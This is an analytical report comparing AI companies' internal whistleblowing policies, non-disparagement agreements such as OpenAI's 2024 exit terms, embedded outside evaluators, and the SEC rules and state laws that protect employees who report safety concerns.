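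OpenAI makes a vaguer promise to reporters who give their names, which it shares with a limited number of people who need to know them. Only the EU appendix requires the reporter's explicit consent before anyone beyond authorised staff learns her identity, unless the law demands disclosure. The appendix also protects information that could reveal her identity, so it would cover the researcher's account of the meeting. Outside the EU, she would have neither protection in writing.

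### Retaliation and complaints about leaders

OpenAI forbids retaliation and defines it broadly, to include demotion, harassment and subtler treatment such as a pattern of isolating someone because she raised a concern. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion is necessary, or nobody who had filed a report could ever get a bad review. But a manager who wanted to punish a researcher for filing one would probably do it through a bad review. If she worked for a federal agency, a judge would make the agency prove that she would have got the same review anyway. OpenAI's policy sets no standard of proof, and the company itself decides whether the review was retaliation.

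Thirty to 45 days after some investigations, OpenAI may ask the person who made the report whether anyone has retaliated against them. Its examples are cases of harassment, discrimination, hostile workplaces and retaliation, so a researcher who reported another kind of problem might not be asked. The follow-up would also come too early to detect retaliation by a manager who waited for the next round of bonuses.

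The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, published a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), two weeks after the policy's date. AIWI points out that the text does not establish that employees can enforce OpenAI's promises beyond the rights statutes already give them. It recommends that anyone with a high-stakes concern see an independent lawyer before reporting it.

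OpenAI has no separate procedure for complaints about its most senior people. Staff check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report, and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. OpenAI said in a 2025 survey that employees could report to a board member or committee, but the 2026 policy lists neither as a contact. An employee with a complaint about the chief executive would therefore have to trust the Compliance team, and AIWI found it unclear how independent that team is of the executives.

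### Going outside the company

OpenAI's policy is clearest on reports to outside authorities. The company tells staff that they are always free to make such reports, including to the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. They need not notify the company in advance, so they can skip the internal channel entirely. OpenAI also says it will protect them from retaliation if they act in good faith, and it points them to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues.

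An OpenAI employee cannot safely go to a newspaper, because the company lists "media leaks" as misconduct, along with other unauthorised disclosures to third parties. Taking documents out of the company's systems is also misconduct "unless protected by law", so an employee who copies evidence for a regulator has to work out for herself whether the law protects her.

The EU appendix is also more permissive about public disclosure. It acknowledges that the law may protect such disclosure if the company or an authority failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. So an engineer in Europe might be able to go to the press lawfully if a report isn't acted on in time, while the general policy treats the same act by a colleague in San Francisco as misconduct.

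OpenAI has good reasons to forbid leaks in general, since a careless one could expose users' data or help someone steal a model. The ban would be easier to defend if safety reviews had a deadline. Without one, an employee waiting for a review has no date after which she could say the internal channel had failed.

### What changed from the 2024 version

OpenAI's first policy was three pages long. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted in December 2025 that its channels ran through the legal team, which would defend the company if a whistleblower sued. The company could choose whether to reply to a report. The new 13-page version moves the coordinating role to Compliance, adds deadlines for misconduct reports and a separate category for AI safety, and sets out country-specific rules.

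AIWI had reviewed the old policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the review.

One of AIWI's complaints about the old version was that employees couldn't tell what would trigger an independent investigation. OpenAI's new version states that safety concerns don't trigger a formal one, which is clearer but gives employees with such concerns no more than they had before. The new version also has no appeal process and no commitment to measure how well the channel works. It omits several of the duties in California's SB 53, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report, although OpenAI may still carry them out.

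### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower document that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's public commitments on assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic hadn't released. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside platform. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. Jared Kaplan held that role at the time, and reports about him went to Anthropic's president.

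Anthropic has since strengthened the rule on complaints about that officer. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, requires that staff be able to choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy doesn't require that member to be from outside management.

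Anthropic also commits to more follow-up on a report than OpenAI commits to on a safety concern. It must investigate promptly, document the report and its findings, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures in the RSP. A reviewer who looked at the reporting process could find out whether anyone had ignored a report, but would not judge whether Anthropic reached the right conclusions.

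The published channel is only for breaches of the RSP. Our researcher would have a decent claim under it, because Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will document the evidence about each model and be candid about the danger. A colleague who thought the RSP itself was too weak would have no breach to report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they follow the procedure and accept a risk that an employee finds appalling, they may not have broken the policy. Anthropic has told surveyors that it also covers safety concerns that involve no breach of the rules, but the public can't read the terms.

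Anthropic has also committed to sharing each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. This could make anonymous complaints about a report's contents harder to trace, because at least 200 people could have written them. At many labs, only a small team would have seen the same evidence.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

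Google's public code of conduct tells employees and contract staff where to take concerns and forbids retaliation, but the detailed policies are internal. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that the public can't find, although its reporting line is public. xAI says its employees have protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, according to a review of public documents by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The same review found no published policy at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Under Alibaba's code of ethics, reports go to a compliance officer.

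The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the companies in 2025. Google made the fullest promises, saying that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that people who file reports may go to the company's leaders or to outside parties if it misses these deadlines. xAI said its policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations, and that it has no specific timelines. Meta's answers do not appear in the published survey.

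The table uses OpenAI's 2026 policy and Anthropic's published documents where they are conclusive, and the codes of conduct and survey answers from 2025 elsewhere.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | Yes | Only for RSP breaches | Code of conduct only | Code of conduct only | No |
| Who is covered | Staff and contractors; former staff in the EU | Current and former staff, contractors, partners | Current and former staff, contractors, partners | Employees; otherwise unclear | Unclear |
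| Safety concerns that break no rule | Yes, by review | Yes, under unpublished terms | Yes, under unpublished terms | Not public | Not explicitly |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, two-way | Yes, two-way | Yes, two-way | Yes, two-way | Yes, but no stated technical protection |
| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety | "Promptly" | 7, 30 and 90 days | Not public | None |
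| Complaints about leaders | Conflict check; board's Audit Committee may hear | Board member, if about the Responsible Scaling Officer | Board member or committee can receive reports | Unclear | No separate channel found |
| Reports to authorities | Protected, no notice needed | Protected | Protected | Partly explained | Protected |

Some of these entries are less useful than others. An employee can at least quote OpenAI's page when arguing that the company should meet its deadlines. Google's deadlines are more complete, but they come from a checkbox answer in a survey.

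### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute used the survey and public documents to score whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each from 0 to 10. It sorted the criteria into five groups and averaged the scores.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channels, access and who is covered | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
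| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Alibaba scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The order of the top three means very little. The overall score gives each group of criteria the same weight, although one has eight criteria and another has four. A plain average of all 29 criteria gives OpenAI 5.2, Google 5.1 and Anthropic 5.0, which puts OpenAI ahead of Google. The gap between these three and the other companies is too large for the weighting to explain, although companies that answered the survey in detail had an advantage.

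The low investigation scores are more informative. All five companies in the table had, or claimed to have, a way to submit reports, but they could show little about what happened to a report afterwards. None scored any points for offering a right of appeal, monitoring retaliation for a year after an investigation, or measuring how well its channel works.

Some scores are hard to accept. OpenAI got 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. It had told the surveyors that it broadly protected outside disclosures, but its attached note mentioned only government agencies, and its next policy listed media leaks as misconduct. Google scored 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had said that it did so. The Institute seems to have accepted some survey answers and discounted others.

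The scores also predate the latest documents. OpenAI scored 0 for acknowledging reports but now promises to do so within two business days, at least for reports of misconduct. Anthropic scored 0 for making its policy accessible but has since published part of it. OpenAI's new check on retaliation would still fall far short of the 12 months the Institute wants.

### The campaign to publish the policies

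AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get six companies, the five in the table and the French developer Mistral, to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 organisations and individuals have signed its appeal. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two levels of openness. The first is publishing the policy, and the second is publishing results, such as how many reports the company received, how many were anonymous, and how many reporters later left. After Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, four of the six had still not published theirs, and none had published results.

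The companies have said little about why they keep their policies private. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked any company with a private policy to explain its reasons. Anthropic, which had not yet published its policy, pointed to a page on its website and said it expected to share more soon. xAI gave no explanation. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions on the subject. One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company.

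Transformer describes executives' fears that whistleblowing could make their companies unmanageable and that staff might release trade secrets in its name. These fears are reasons to think hard about what a policy allows, but not much of a reason to keep the policy secret. Anyone can download OpenAI's 13-page policy, which forbids leaks, and a competitor who read all of it would learn nothing about how to build a model.

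The text of a whistleblowing policy matters less than whether managers respect it, but publishing the policy lets employees read it at home without anyone at work knowing. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures directly. Another said that managers automatically learned when somebody took the training on internal whistleblowing. These are single accounts, but the worry is easy to understand. A company could plausibly object that preparing an internal document for release takes time, but its lawyers presumably check such a policy before employees get it, so the extra work should be modest.

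The most likely unstated reason for not publishing is legal. If a company publishes a promise and then breaks it, employees, regulators and journalists can quote the promise against it. This real drawback for the company is also why publishing is useful to everyone else.

Publishing results is harder, since a lab with three reports a year could reveal who made a report by describing it. Publishing only annual totals would mostly avoid this. Companies in other industries publish statistics on their whistleblowing cases. In a 2024 study cited by AIWI, 54% of 70 Dutch companies did so.

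### Evaluators inside the labs

Since October 2026, the researcher might also have been able to talk to outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators in November.

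Neither lab's published reporting policy gives staff a right to take their concerns to these evaluators. OpenAI's policy, which predates the arrangement, protects reports to government bodies, and METR isn't one. The policy also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee is presumably authorised to answer an evaluator's question about a test, but it is much less clear that she is authorised to volunteer that her managers deleted a result. Anthropic's RSP names company officials and board members as recipients of reports, but not the evaluators.

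The evaluators would be well placed to act on such a tip. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that their role would include reporting incidents and verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator who heard about the deletion could make a wider request for safety files and find the gap without mentioning the researcher, much as an IG can with a broad audit.

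Publication is less certain. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the company made no redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot block METR's findings under the new arrangement. The company can still require redactions, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. A reader would therefore probably learn that METR was worried, but might not learn about the deleted test.

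*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't act as a check at all because it has too few staff, has close social ties to people at the labs, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and a group without formal power can still embarrass a company by publishing. The point about social ties matters more to a potential reporter. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties, and an employee may wonder whether the person she told would keep her name confidential. No law like section 407 forbids an evaluator from revealing it.

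How some evaluators are funded is also a concern. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed a team, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The labs could make this route usable with a short policy amendment that names the embedded evaluators as permitted recipients of disclosures and extends the ban on retaliation to protect people who approach them. The evaluators would also need to promise those people confidentiality.

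### Measured against an IG's hotline

The best lab channels match an IG's hotline in the reports they accept. They take anonymous reports, don't ask for proof, and accept warnings about dangers that break no law.

AI labs' internal channels communicate better with people who report concerns than inspectors general (IGs) do. The DoD Hotline doesn't have to reply to a complainant, while OpenAI promises to reply to a report of misconduct within two business days. DISA's IG won't write back to an anonymous email account, but OpenAI's Compliance team can ask an anonymous reporter questions through the Integrity Line. A lab's leaders can also act on a report immediately, whereas an IG has to persuade someone else to act.

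The labs' channels lack nearly all the features that make an inspector general hard for management to control, including a statutory right to records and a legislature to report to. Anthropic's quarterly updates go to its own board, which is better than nothing, but the board is still part of the company.

AI labs lack an outside examiner like GAO, whose checks exposed the DoD IG's open folders. No one has published a similar test of OpenAI's statement about metadata. Anthropic's yearly outside review comes closest, but it covers the RSP's main procedures in general. The Pentagon publishes how many people contact its hotline and how many cases result, but no leading lab regularly publishes either number.

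## OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and how contracts silence employees

An employee who gives up on her lab's reporting channel can resign and tell the public what she knows, unless a contract forbids it. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars.

### How equity gives a company leverage

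AI labs pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. An employee earns it in stages, and once a portion has "vested" she thinks of it as hers, like salary already received. Employees of a public company such as Google can sell vested shares on the stock market, but OpenAI was private in 2024, so its staff had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges.

A private company can pressure a departing employee by threatening to cancel her equity or to exclude her from sales of it. Equity she can't sell is of little use to her, though the second threat sounds milder and the company can truthfully say it has taken nothing away.

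Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's exit papers contained lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Departing employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later criticised the company. The terms also barred them from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

Because of this secrecy, job candidates couldn't learn about the terms from people who had left, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was quiet by choice. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, answered "no comment" when someone asked him why, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a roundup of the departures.

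Employees had little warning of the non-disparagement terms when they joined. According to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online forum discussion, the employment contract mentioned only that they would have to sign a "general release" on leaving or forfeit their equity. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so few people would expect it to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

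### What happened in May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. AIWI values that equity at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* reports that it made up 85% of his family's net worth. Without it, they would have had roughly $350,000.

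Piper's story made the terms public on May 17. A follow-up in Vox five days later, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, showed how the company got people to sign. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. The company told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was doing things by the book. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

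After a former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead, in its next set of papers, to make him ineligible for future tender offers.

OpenAI responded to the first story by saying it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Kokotajlo had said publicly that he had to give up his. Both accounts could be true if he left believing the equity was gone but the company never formally cancelled it.

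On May 18, Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, writing that the exit papers should never have mentioned cancelling equity and that he had not known they did. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, which was weeks before a journalist exposed it.

The documents in Vox's second story made the claim of ignorance harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep her equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. Those papers contained the 60-day rule and gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers.

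Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know what the papers said, but it doesn't prove that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, so his statement isn't conclusive either.

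By May 22, OpenAI had gone further than Altman's apology by removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also promised not to take vested equity from people who hadn't signed the exit papers, which should have covered Kokotajlo.

The release left some doubt about who was free to speak. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, a second roundup, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed contacting everyone, and that anyone it had left out couldn't complain without breaking their agreement. There is no evidence that OpenAI deliberately left anyone out. It could have removed the doubt by publishing the release, so that nobody had to rely on an email.

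OpenAI had also said less about tender offers than about cancellation. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect this to change, but it didn't promise that. In June, CNBC reported that the company would treat current and former employees the same in tender offers.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the 13 were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

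They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account while governments don't regulate them effectively, and that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal acts, while many of AI's risks break no law. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
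2. Current and former employees get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They may also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first request deals directly with OpenAI's exit papers, and it is hard to see a good reason to refuse it. In the fourth, the signatories asked for much more. They wanted employees to stay free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that employees should use such a process first once there was one, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

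A company could reasonably object that each employee would decide for herself whether the process was adequate, and that she can't take back a disclosure if she is wrong. That is a good reason to define "failed", for instance by setting a deadline after which an unanswered report counts as a failure. OpenAI's current reporting policy treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct and sets no deadline for reviewing safety concerns, so it doesn't meet the fourth request.

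### Anthropic's agreements

A post on the forum LessWrong reported that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that departing employees couldn't mention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied there in early July 2024 that the company had included the terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since June, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

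Paying severance in exchange for silence is fairer than OpenAI's offer, because the departing employee gets money she wasn't already owed and can refuse it without losing anything she has earned. But the public loses the same information either way, and someone who has just lost her job may not be able to afford to refuse.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, made its correction only after outsiders had raised the matter. In October 2024 it committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy that any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This is better than a one-time release because it also covers people who leave later, though Anthropic can amend its own policy.

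### The SEC complaint and the letters from Congress

On July 1, 2024, lawyers for "one or more" anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The letter, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, followed a formal complaint from the whistleblowers.

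Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's contracts:

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
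- a ban on revealing agreements that were themselves unlawful
- a waiver of the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers

The consent requirement is the most serious of these, because an employee who has to ask her employer for permission to go to the authorities reveals that she is a whistleblower before anyone can protect her.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, fine it for each improper agreement, and order it to correct its culture of secrecy. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, according to Legal Dive. The public couldn't check this claim because OpenAI didn't publish the policy until October.

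Five senators led by Brian Schatz also wrote to Altman that summer, asking about non-disparagement agreements among other questions on safety and security (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). NDTV reported that Kwon answered that OpenAI would not enforce such agreements against current or former employees unless they were mutual. The senators had also asked about the company's power to exclude people from tender offers, but OpenAI did not answer that question and only repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

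Grassley (2024) asked how many requests OpenAI had received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had permitted each disclosure. If the contracts required consent, the company would have records of these requests. A total of zero, however, could mean either that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask.

Senator Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman another letter about the clauses. Trahan was also one of the two House members who asked GAO to study how non-disclosure agreements affect reports to the government.

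### Why a leaver signs

Suppose a researcher leaves a lab with finances like Kokotajlo's: $2 million in vested equity and $350,000 in other assets. She wants to stay free to criticise the lab, so she considers refusing to sign. On average, refusing will cost her

*p* × *E* + *L*

where *E* is her equity, *p* is the chance that she loses it, and *L* is what she pays her lawyer, say $50,000.

Her lawyer thinks a court would probably refuse to enforce the threat. He estimates a 40% chance that the lab will try to take her equity and a 25% chance that it will succeed if it tries, so *p* = 10%. Refusing therefore costs her $200,000 in expected equity and $50,000 in fees, even though the law is probably on her side.

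The average understates the problem, because the loss would take most of what she owns. Economists often model this caution by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth hurts her equally. The table's last column uses that assumption to estimate how much she would pay to avoid the risk.

| Chance of losing the equity | Average loss | What she would pay to avoid the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
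| 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,440,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $410,000 |
| 2% | $40,000 | $90,000 |

Even at 2%, the risk and the lawyer's bill together come to about $140,000. In return she gets a freedom to speak that mostly benefits other people. Most of the departing employees in Vox's account gave in to the pressure, which isn't surprising given these figures.

The lab pays almost nothing for her silence. It never has to sue her, and suing would attract the publicity it wants to avoid. If it controls the tender offers, it can punish her without going to court by leaving her out of the next sale. She then has to decide whether to spend years and a lot of money suing to be included.

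Secrecy also keeps her estimate of *p* high. If she could ask 50 former colleagues whether the lab had ever cancelled anyone's equity, and they all said no, she might lower her estimate from 10% to 2%. But OpenAI's agreement forbade former employees to discuss it. The company said that it had never cancelled anyone's equity only after the story broke. If true, few facts would have been more useful to a departing employee.

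OpenAI's agreement may not have been enforceable. The forum discussion *Call for Attorneys* argues that contract law generally requires a company to give something in return for a new promise, and OpenAI was offering only equity that people had already earned. The commenter behind this argument hadn't seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ. California's "Silenced No More Act", in force since 2022, also forbids separation terms that would stop departing employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, but it doesn't clearly help someone who wants to warn about a danger that breaks no law. An employee with seven days to decide would have had trouble finding a lawyer, let alone settling these questions.

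### GAO's report on non-disclosure agreements

GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) supports the idea that an unenforceable clause can still silence people. GAO reviewed agency documents and data and interviewed officials from the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Internal Revenue Service and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It also interviewed six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers and others who receive their reports.

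At least four of the six organisations told GAO that overly restrictive or unclear agreements discourage employees from reporting. They explained that courts will probably not enforce very broad agreements, but the employees who signed them may not know this. Specialists from two organisations added that the cost of a lawyer can deter people before they report anything.

The FTC's experience is stronger evidence, because its officials described what had happened in their own investigations. Some people with useful information had refused to cooperate or limited their cooperation because of a non-disclosure agreement. Others agreed to talk only after notifying the company under investigation, as their contracts required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC's competition bureau had announced in June 2023 that it considered contract terms unenforceable if they impede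 its investigations. Some of the refusals may have come before that announcement, but it could help only witnesses who heard about it and believed it.

GAO's report is good evidence that agreements keep some employees quiet. It can't show how often this happens, or how many of those employees would have reported something important, because GAO chose the agencies and organisations by judgement and didn't survey employees. Several of the organisations also campaign for whistleblowers.

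OSHA won't close a retaliation case if the settlement between the employee and employer restricts the employee's right to give information to the government. A regulator that had to approve AI labs' exit agreements could use the same remedy, but no regulator has that responsibility.

### The SEC's rule against silencing

A company violates SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never enforces it. The rule's text, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation.

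The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) shows how little a company has to do to break the rule. Between 2020 and 2024, about 148 people leaving the shoe retailer signed severance agreements that expressly allowed them to report to the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. The SEC found a violation even though it knew of no one the clause had deterred and no attempt to enforce it.

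The size of whistleblower awards helps explain the SEC's reasoning. A whistleblower whose information leads to sanctions above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects, or between $1 million and $3 million if it collects $10 million. The award may make the career risk of reporting bearable, and OpenAI's alleged waiver would also have removed it.

The rule also applies to private companies. The SEC (2023) charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, over a similar waiver, so being private would not have exempted OpenAI.

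According to GAO, the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting by November 2024. Eleven of them came in fiscal 2024, the most in any year, and the largest penalty was $18 million. Enforcement since then is harder to follow because the fiscal 2025 report from the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower includes figures for tips and awards but not the number of these cases.

Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that the Foot Locker case, in May 2026, was the first under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins. The article presents the case as a sign that enforcement will continue. It may be, but one case in more than a year is far fewer than 11. By May 2026, nearly two years after the complaint about OpenAI, the SEC had announced no case against the company over its agreements.

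Courts have not fully tested the rule's legal basis either. Regulatory Oversight notes that companies have settled these cases, so no court has decided whether the wording at issue impedes whistleblowers. Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* discusses whether the SEC had the power to adopt the rule, though it cites a New York federal district court that rejected one such challenge.

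The rule's biggest weakness for AI safety is that it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. The researcher whose managers deleted a worrying test result might have something to report to the SEC if she also knew that the lab had told investors the model passed every test. If the lab had told investors nothing about the tests, she probably wouldn't, however dangerous the model was. The rule also doesn't protect her if she talks to a newspaper or an outside safety organisation. Members of Congress have proposed broader bans on such clauses for this reason.

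The penalties are also small for a large lab. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or about $1,000 for each person who signed. At that rate, a lab that had silenced 500 people would pay $500,000, less than many of its researchers hold in equity. Even the record $18 million penalty is about 0.02% of the $80 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in May 2024. Departing employees don't get the money, and the SEC can't give a whistleblower her job back. Companies probably worry more about the publicity and the chance that a forgotten template will embarrass them years later. Foot Locker had begun removing its clause before the SEC contacted it, and a competitor had bought the company before the case ended.

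### What confidentiality does and doesn't justify

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor who learned how a lab trains its models could copy years of work. A thief who learned about an unpatched security flaw could steal a model. Someone could use a detailed account of a dangerous capability to cause harm. Researchers also need to argue frankly. A researcher who expects her messages to appear in a newspaper may not write that she thinks a model is unsafe, and the lab would lose a warning it needed.

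These reasons justify a non-disclosure agreement covering code, model weights, training methods and security flaws. They also partly support keeping private who said what in a meeting, but they don't justify treating everything inside a lab as equally secret. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from the much larger category of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. A former employee could reveal that a lab released a model after it failed a safety test without explaining how to build the model or how to misuse it.

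The details that make a warning credible may also help a competitor or a criminal, and an employee may misjudge which ones are safe to reveal. This is a reason to let her take the full evidence to a government office that can keep it secret, while she limits what she tells the public.

Federal agencies already work under a similar rule. As POGO explains, they may not use non-disclosure policies to restrict lawful whistleblowing to Congress, IGs or OSC. Even the National Security Agency, whose agreements cover secrets at least as sensitive as a lab's, must include whistleblower protections in them. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) examined whether it had done so.

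A non-disclosure agreement already protects any of these secrets that a ban on disparagement would. The ban also prohibits opinions and criticism based on public facts. A former employee who wrote that the company was reckless, citing only its published safety reports, would breach the ban without revealing any secrets. Hiding the agreement itself doesn't protect any technology either. If a former employee leaks a trade secret, the company can ask a court for an injunction and damages, so it doesn't need the power to cancel her equity without going to court.

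Mutual agreements, which OpenAI kept, are a harder case. When an executive and a company part on bad terms, both may want an end to public attacks, and each gives up something to get it. But people with the bargaining power to negotiate such a deal are often senior and may know the most about how the company weighed a risk. An exception for safety concerns would let both sides stop the personal attacks without keeping that knowledge from the public.

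## Whistleblower laws that now cover AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law, but not those who warn about dangers that break no law. SB 53 partly closed that gap in January 2026. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, and a Connecticut law took effect in October. New York and Illinois have AI laws that take effect in January 2027, but their older employment laws already protect people who report serious dangers.

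### Who counts as a covered employee in California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" frontier developers and have more duties. Developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders may struggle to tell which companies the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one.

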